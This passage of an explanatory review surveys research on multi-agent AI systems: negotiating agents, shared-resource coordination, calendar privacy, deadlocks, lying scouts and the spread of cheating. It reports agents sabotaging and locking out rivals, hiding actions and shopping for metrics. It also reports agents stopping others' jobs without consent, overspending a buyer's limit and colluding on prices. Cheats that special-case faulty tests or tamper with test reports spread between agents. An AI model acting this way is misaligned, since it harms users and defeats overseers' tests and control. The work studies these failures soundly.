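| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Max got the most as a buyer and the least as a seller, whichever model it faced. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, averaging more than half of the surplus against each of the others across both roles. A company that only buys might therefore prefer Qwen3-Max, while one that only sells has reason to avoid it. Liang and Xu used the same basic prompts throughout, so these preferences could change with different instructions.

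Among models from the same company, the more capable model did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5 Mini, while GPT-5 Mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it held out longer.

Stronger models have also done better when trading real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* in December 2025, Claude interviewed employees about belongings they might sell and things they might buy. Each person's agent then haggled with the others on a $100 budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. In two further runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Liang and Xu note that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. According to The Decoder,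 the people who got worse deals didn't notice, so a company probably can't rely on complaints to learn that its users' agents are bargaining badly.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a study of retail purchases in which buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. Buyers can lose much more when their agent exceeds their spending limit. In one example from the study, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

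Evidence is mixed on whether better instructions can make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents exchanged books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent asked to compare two books agreed with its user's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

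Instructions seem to have mattered more in a competition that MIT Sloan describes. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite the results as evidence that the strategy in the prompt is a central influence. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because contestants trying to win probably wrote more varied prompts than Anthropic tried.

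### Five parties and a saboteur

When more than two sides negotiate, an agent also has to judge whose objections are sincere. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn this from experience. In its framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate over a project with five issues, such as its budget and location. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants no deal and tries to prevent one while sounding reasonable. If it always votes no, a deal passes only if the other four all vote yes.

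The same parties then negotiate over a new project. They can't consult the earlier conversations, but each keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. In one version, an agent counts the good and bad signs in another's behaviour, and a formula turns the counts into a score. If we ignore some adjustments, three good signs and one bad one give a score of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. In another version, the agents judge behaviour using a fixed list of measures, and in a third they use their own criteria.

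The agents identified the saboteur within a few games. But without instructions on how to use the scores, they didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores. With instructions, the rate of agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Similarly, knowing who the expert was didn't help Pappu and colleagues' teams in the survival exercises. In TASMAN, a useful response would be to offer concessions to the other parties instead of the saboteur.

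A higher agreement rate is an improvement only if the deals are worth accepting. In baseline games, GPT-5.4 Mini agents agreed 99.5% of the time without reasoning first, but their rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its reservation value, was 67.8%. With reasoning, they agreed 95.5% of the time and the invalid rate fell to 14.7%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning lowered the agreement rate from 66.5% to 41.5% and the invalid rate from 45.9% to zero.

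### Three incompatible orders

Many competing requests leave room for compromise, as when two people want the same hour and one could easily take another. Anthropic tested a conflict in which at most one agent could do what its user had asked. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic watched what they did over four hours, in 120 runs with each model.

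With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
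- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

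In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They explained their own orders, apologised, removed the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to step in. This seems the best available outcome, since the agents couldn't know which order their users would have dropped.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to build a version in each language, compare their performance and keep the best one. The agent with orders to use Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result, although it meant abandoning their users' instructions.

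## Is it better to have one agent per person or one agent for everyone?

The agents told to rewrite one program in three different languages could not all succeed. But when people want time on the same machine or part of the same budget, they can usually compromise. Each person can send an agent to look for a compromise, or everyone can send their requests to one coordinator that acts for the whole group.

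Paliskara and colleagues compared coordinators with silent and peer-to-peer teams in 77 scenarios across four settings. They turned 74 of these into a benchmark called MAMUBench. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every setting. The people in a scenario want different things, but the score measures how well the group does as a whole. The models could handle each request on its own, so a low score suggests a problem with coordination.

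### A night's computing budget

In the first setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers share a token budget for overnight jobs. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that together need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 tests are evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 tests are routine, and Rosa's job can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs.

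The jobs start by themselves within 25 minutes, and any agent can stop any job. If nobody stops anything, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when the jobs are only about a third complete. Unfinished jobs count for nothing, so an even split is close to the worst possible plan. These are the average scores over 25 scenarios, as a share of the best achievable outcome:

| Model | Coordinator | Silent team | Peer-to-peer team |
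|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 7% | 30% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 2% | 12% |

Teams did much better when they could send messages, but they still reached less than half of the coordinator's score. The coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios that counted for Opus 5, and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios for each of the other models.

Many agents on the larger teams never tried to change a job. The share that did fell from 82% on teams of 4 to 25% on teams of 16 with GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. In 96% of runs with 16 GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the night. The larger teams also had different jobs to run, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

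GPT and Qwen agents went to the other extreme. They stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent from those people's agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which makes sense because the best plan requires somebody to stop Omar's tests. But Omar might be unhappy that a stranger's agent stopped them without asking, and the group's score doesn't measure that. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human judgements.

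As a remedy, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Telling the other agents not to argue with the lead's decisions made almost no further difference.

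### Four fixes and one test machine

In the second setting, four people each want a fix added to a shared program before a release. Every fix must first pass automated tests, and only one or two machines can run them. In the hardest scenario, the tests need 130 minutes of machine time and the release is 105 minutes away. The best plan drops a minor change to how links are displayed and completes the other three fixes, the most important of which closes a security hole.

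The teams had trouble putting the important fixes first. For any two completed fixes, the more valuable one went first 19% to 49% of the time, which is no better than a random order. The coordinator got the order right 97% to 100% of the time. The table shows the value of the completed fixes as a share of the best plan, averaged over three scenarios.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
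| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 81% | 78% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priorities | 96% | 83% |
| Same, with instructions to drop the last fix | 81% | 98% |
| Team with a lead, all knowing the priorities | 76% | 83% |
| Same, with the lead dropping the last fix at once | 97% | 97% |

The last four rows come from only four or five runs per scenario, so the differences between them are uncertain. For example, it isn't clear why telling agents to drop the last fix would help Sonnet 5 and hurt Opus 5. But adding a lead evidently wasn't enough by itself. In the hardest scenario, a lead without any guidance on what matters most was one more agent to coordinate with, and the team's score fell from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5.

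### A clinic with no free appointments

In the third setting, patients phone a clinic whose calendar is full. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent has to free up someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. A case counts as a success only if the agent does both. Each team has 17 to 52 agents, one per caller.

Dennis Ashfold is 77 and takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. A dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong, so he needs a blood test today. In one version of the scenario, he explains all this when he calls. In the other, he asks only to move next week's test. His daughter, who is talking to a different agent about her inhaler, mentions his new tablets. Paliskara and colleagues call the facts assembled in the first version and scattered in the second. These are the success rates over 12 scenarios of each kind:

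| Model | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

With the GPT models and Sonnet 5, most of the team's disadvantage disappeared when each patient told one agent everything. These teams mainly struggled to get the daughter's remark to an agent that would act on it.

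Opus 5's team did about equally badly in both versions, so its problem was different. For 80% of the scattered patients it missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. But the agents offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

Silent teams matched or beat peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5 the silent team scored 81.0% against 69.5%, and with Qwen3.8-max 80.9% against 76.5%. Important facts could still reach the silent agents through the shared patient notes. Messaging may also have hurt the peer-to-peer teams, because sending a message ended an agent's turn. An agent that wrote to a colleague before making a booking gave others a chance to act first. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they ran the silent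 teams only five times per scenario.

The remedy was a set of instructions for every agent. Under the most important one, agents could not let an urgent caller go without a same-day booking until they had looked for a routine appointment to move. Others required them to act on facts they heard from a relative and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%, and Sonnet 5's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above its coordinator's 74.2%. For Opus 5, the rule about urgent callers worked about equally well with any of the other instructions. Sonnet 5 benefited more when the instructions included acting on what relatives said.

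### The dinner order

In the fourth setting, agents place one food order or book one trip for 4, 8 or 16 people. One person has made a request that affects what the others can have. For example, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend the shared budget on an expensive certified gluten-free meal for him. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him. An order that follows his request costs $91.90.

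With Opus 5, the coordinator respected the request 88% of the time and the peer-to-peer team did so 44% of the time. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely respected the request, since only one agent had read it. The coordinator also did better on nine scenarios where more was at stake, such as one where a person has to eat early because of medication.

Across four models, the agent that placed the order was sent the request, or already had it, in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because a new message enters an agent's context only after its current turn ends. An agent that adds the last dish, checks the total and places the order in one turn will miss a message that arrives during that turn.

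When the request was in context, the final order respected it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not. Late reading therefore explains much of the failure, but agents also often ignored a request they could see. In 65% to 77% of runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that went against the request, and in one run Sonnet 5 agents did so 519 times.

Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies by repeating failed runs. Some repeated runs succeed by luck, so the first row of the table is the baseline for the others.

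| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, plus notes on the order and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Restricting who could order made no difference, because the lead could still order without reading its messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them worked much better. In a separate test, written rules against ordering early or changing other people's dishes raised the team's success from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. Agents can't ignore a block in the ordering software, but they often broke the written rules. Even with the rules, more than 90% of the harmful changes to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

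### Did the coordinator get the same help?

Teams with help overtook the coordinator in the clinic, on the shared program, and in the smaller groups sharing a computing budget. But the coordinator kept its original instructions each time, so these results don't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

The difference was especially large for the computing budget. The team's lead had instructions to spend tokens where they would achieve the most, even if that meant unequal shares. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which could easily encourage an agent to give everyone a little and finish nothing. The lead was also very nearly a coordinator, because it was the only agent able to change jobs. Its success is therefore better evidence for putting someone in charge than for using separate agents.

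In the clinic, the coordinator never received the stricter booking rule. Opus 5's coordinator failed in about 16% of cases, and the rule might have prevented many of those failures too. The release manager's list of priorities would probably have helped the coordinator less, because the coordinator already completed the fixes in nearly the right order. An instruction to drop one fix immediately might have helped more, because the coordinator reached only 79% of the best plan in the hardest scenario.

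The researchers kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which favours the coordinator. The screening ensures that the cases are solvable, but it excludes any on which a coordinator does badly and a team might do well.

A coordinator seems to do better than separate agents when nobody has planned how the agents should work together, but it seems a good rule can close the gap. To find out which is better with good rules, researchers would have to test both with the same rules.

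### What a coordinator gets to see

The dinner coordinator could open everyone's notes, including their health notes. Darius's colleagues would not normally see his diagnosis, and he might not want an agent that also works for them to read it. A buyer has an even stronger reason not to tell a maximum price to an agent that also represents the seller. People may also use agents from different companies, and there may be nobody with the authority to replace those agents with a single one.

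In CalBench, the calendar test by Zou and colleagues, a coordinator isn't an option because all five calendars are private. If an entry is an intake session at an eating disorder clinic, that person's agent may need to share that the hour is taken, but it doesn't need to share why.

For each new meeting, the agents first exchange messages. An agent that isn't invited can then move an older meeting to make room if someone has asked it to. Finally, each of the three participants separately enters the new meeting in its own calendar. The booking succeeds only if all three choose the same slot and the calendars of everyone in each earlier meeting still agree on its time.

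Zou and colleagues build each task around a hidden schedule that works, so there is always a solution. A solver called CP-SAT, which sees all five calendars, finds the schedule in which users give up the least overall. The researchers then measure how much more each agent's user gave up than in the solver's schedule. They measure unfairness separately, as how far that excess is from the average for the five agents.

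They also measure how much each agent learns about the others' calendars. Before any messages, an observer gives each slot in another person's calendar a 50% chance of being occupied. The leakage is the total change in these beliefs:

leakage = Σ<sub>slots</sub> |belief afterwards − 0.5|

If Ben's agent becomes certain that Ana is free at 10, the leakage rises by 0.5. If it becomes certain about all 16 slots, the leakage is 8.

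### Programs that share more or less

Zou and colleagues ran programs that don't use language models on the same tasks to see what different amounts of disclosure can achieve. The results below are for the tasks in which some errands are worse to move than others.

| Program | What participants send | Meetings booked | Excess cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to the organiser | 100% | 0.32 | 0.665 | 12.40 |
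| DSM, favouring low cost | A wide range of offers | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.816 | 23.55 |
| SD-MAP | Only whether a proposed slot works | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.376 | 0.08 |
| DSM, favouring privacy | A narrow range of offers | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.865 | 0.00 |

The two programs that revealed almost nothing failed to book many of the meetings, and the meetings they did book were expensive. But revealing more did not always help, since the low-cost version of DSM leaked nearly twice as much as IMAP and did slightly worse on every other measure.

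IMAP is also a useful compromise between a coordinator and separate agents. One participant collects everyone's ratings of how inconvenient each slot is and chooses a slot, but never learns the reasons behind the ratings, such as a medical appointment. People who refuse to share their whole calendar with a coordinator might accept sharing these ratings. The weakness is that they can exaggerate them.

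### Who pays for silence

The LLM agents could describe their costs only in general words. Each game mixed agents running different models. These are the results for the same kind of task:

| Model | Meetings booked | Excess cost | Unfairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.627 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.376 | 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.721 | 7.21 |
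| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.748 | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.662 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.913 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.964 | 15.27 |

The leakage figures for the LLM agents can't be compared with those for the programs, because they come from asking each agent after every round what it believed about the others' calendars. Leakage was higher when another model judged it from the messages, so the figures are probably too low. However, the researchers found no case of an agent revealing the private reason for an appointment.

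Models that leaked more generally booked more meetings. This pattern is loose, with only seven models in mixed groups, but it fits the results from the programs. Leakage was not related to excess cost in the same way. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Mini leaked the least and booked almost the same share of meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost was six times Llama 4 Maverick's.

The two models must have kept different things private. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to leave out its costs, so the other agents lacked the information they needed to share the burden fairly, and its own users gave up more than they had to.

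The same thing can happen to Ben. The inconvenience to Ben of meeting at 11 is 4, and the inconvenience to Ana of meeting at 16 is 3. If Ana's agent says that 16 is inconvenient and Ben's agent says only that Ben is available at both times, the group will naturally choose 11. Ben's agent has protected a little of Ben's privacy but left Ben with the worse hour. It could have said that 11 was difficult without giving the reason.

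The number of messages is a poor measure of whether agents shared the right facts. In these tasks, every model sent between 3.2 and 3.8 messages per booked meeting. Llama 4 Maverick sent the fewest and had the lowest excess cost, though that figure excludes meetings it failed to book.

### Sharing a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had already studied whether LLM agents can share a resource with nobody in charge. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, they introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk, after which the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

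If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain and double to 80. After another month at that rate, the lake holds 40 tons, less than the 60 the agents would try to catch in the third month. An agent trying only to maximize its own catch over the year therefore has reason to hold back, as long as the others do too.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of three similar problems: the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most of the smaller models used up the resource almost immediately. Among the four models that ever did reasonably well, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. In most conversations, the agents settled on a catch that the lake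 could sustain.

However, agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3%.

Adding one sentence made resources last four months longer on average. Agents were told that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month, which the researchers describe as asking "What if everybody does that?" Because the sentence contains the safe amount, some of the gain may come from sparing the agents a calculation that many of them got wrong.

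These models are far behind current ones, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest. The simulation is still in use, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

### Five philosophers and five forks

Agents can also fail by blocking one another. In a classic puzzle from computer science, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. This is called a deadlock, and programs can get stuck the same way when each holds something another needs.

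In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five copies of a model played the dining philosophers. When all five acted at once without messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13%. The random agents deadlocked less often because they didn't all do the same thing, whereas copies of one model with the same instructions tend to reach for the same side.

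Taking turns prevented deadlocks with three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out.

The researchers then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 or 30 runs of each:

| Change | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
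| Instructions to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instructions to vary the timing of moves | 0% |
| A fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% |

One round of messages is not enough because all the agents announce their plans at the same time. An agent that learns its neighbour wants the same fork must act before it can propose something else. With three rounds the agents can revise their plans, although they took the action they had announced only 76% of the time.

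The fixed rule worked without any messages. Even-numbered philosophers take the fork on their right first, and odd-numbered ones take the fork on their left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork and one of them gets nothing, so the philosophers can't all end up holding one fork each. The group ate 0.73 meals per step under this rule, compared with 0.56 after three rounds of discussion, and made at most about a quarter as many calls to the model.

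Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their results when they conclude that the rules around the agents determine the outcome and the model's ability does not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed greatly under the same rules, and only Gemini was tested with the full set of changes. Still, where a good rule exists, agents can follow it without a coordinator and without revealing anything about their users. But someone has to give every agent the same rule, which is hard when the agents belong to strangers. Often only the company that runs the shared calendar or shopping cart can do this.

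## What goes wrong when agents rely on each other's messages?

Agents that follow a fixed rule about forks don't need to trust each other's messages. Most teams need more trust, because an agent often can't check what it's told. Honest mistakes can then spread, at a rate that depends on how the team is arranged. Other problems arise when agents lie, copy one another or leave another agent out of the conversation.

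### One lying scout

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice that a source is lying. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scouts, which are scripts rather than models, send it partly overlapping reports. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout may be unreliable, but it can find out because the liar's reports eventually contradict those of the honest scouts.

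Suppose traffic moves at 50 km/h on the northern road and 45 km/h on the southern road. Three scouts report on the northern road. Two report 50, and the third lies and reports 20. A listener that averages the three reports estimates 40 for the northern road and wrongly goes south, while a listener that has already caught the liar ignores the 20 and goes north.

Anthropic tested how well models choose a route from scouts' reports when one scout lies, and compared them with two baselines. The first trusts every scout and averages their reports, while the second ignores the liar once its reports contradict those of two other scouts. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first baseline and the second. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

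Making agents more suspicious in general would not fix this. An agent that ignored every unconfirmed report would be fairly safe from the liar. But in HiddenBench's village evacuation, only one leader knew that the dam was about to release water, so a group that followed the same rule would dismiss that warning and might send everyone towards the bridge. Anthropic makes the same point about its own tests, where more suspicion helps against a liar but makes hidden profiles harder to solve, and more trust does the reverse.

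The second baseline avoids this problem because it drops sources that others have contradicted but keeps those that nobody has confirmed. However, it needs repeated dealings with the same sources, and it can go wrong if two of them make the same mistake. Mythos 5 did best both with the lying scout and on hidden profiles, so a model can improve at both.

Agents can also check too much, and checks cost time and money. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with imperfect partners, with the odds and costs stated. In 32 of the scenarios, the best first move was not to run a check. Across the seven models, that made 224 cases, and the models ran a check in 108 of them. Of those checks, 61 would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models ran a test that cost 0.30 but would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average.

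GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, making the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Other models also skipped some worthwhile checks, so excessive caution doesn't explain all their mistakes.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from an accurate message. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

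Suppose a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits a working addition program and fails, or reports the faulty test, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2.

When GPT-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

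A third of team members cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it.

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on several models:

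| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and about 80% of the agents were GPT-5.6-luna.

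Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating too. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that information. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid compares this with people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Some results suggest a less social explanation, that agents learn how to pass and what the checker lets through. Agents could run the visible tests themselves, so even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed them. Showing single agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate made no difference. In another experiment, though, all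 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

The habit carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

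Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

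On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every network also had a planted cheater, so there was no network without one for comparison. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. But cheating rose to 14% among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had seen no cheat to copy.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings about the faulty test. These warnings kept cheating in the networks to 12%, but they worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted. In teams where an honest agent had posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

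Which models copy cheats also depends on the kind of cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. Other agents then received ten of their programs as examples. The table shows how often those agents' own code passed by tampering:

| Model | Examples that mostly changed the test report | Examples that mostly ended the test early |
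|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of these models copied the first kind of tampering more often, possibly because it uses a configuration file that looks like ordinary test set-up. Here a Claude model copied the most and a GPT model the least, the reverse of Vaid's result. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither gives a general ranking.

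Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. On hard tasks, some chains kept cheating after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the justifications for it in the code became more frequent and persuasive. Agents that assigned work could also come to favour the cheaters, without cheating themselves.

Outside such experiments, agents have also pooled information in ways their developers did not authorize, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

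### Copies that choose alike

A second agent's agreement is weak evidence if both agents run on the same model. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, the program around them and the model underneath. When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to make the same choice, even with a huge number of options.

In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Group members with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

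Agents that make the same choices can all make the same harmful mistake at once. Suppose 30 agents each have a 10% chance of deleting an important file. If they err independently, about three of them will do it, and the chance that all 30 will is practically zero. If they always choose alike, the average is still three deletions, but there is a 10% chance that all 30 agents delete a file and a 90% chance that none does.

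Anthropic saw a milder version of this when agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Agents that asked more often had a better chance of getting the next free place, and they had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Copies of the same model may also be poor at catching one another's errors. Anderson argues that the monitor for a group of agents should run on a different model, ideally from a different family, because something that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

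### Prices that match to the penny

Agents can also coordinate too well, at the expense of people outside the group. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. This is a version of the Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 15, one seller can win all the customers by charging 14.99. Another can then charge 14.98, and in theory the price falls until it is barely above 10. If the sellers all stay at 15, they earn more and customers pay more.

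When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same, and copies of one model might pick the same price without colluding. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices stayed above cost, which matters more. If they stayed well above cost, banning private messages would not protect customers, because the sellers were watching prices that customers also need to see.

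### Objections that go nowhere

An employee who objects to a harmful plan can sometimes stop it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in simulated organisations of agents with different roles and a common goal, using 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with avoiding harm.

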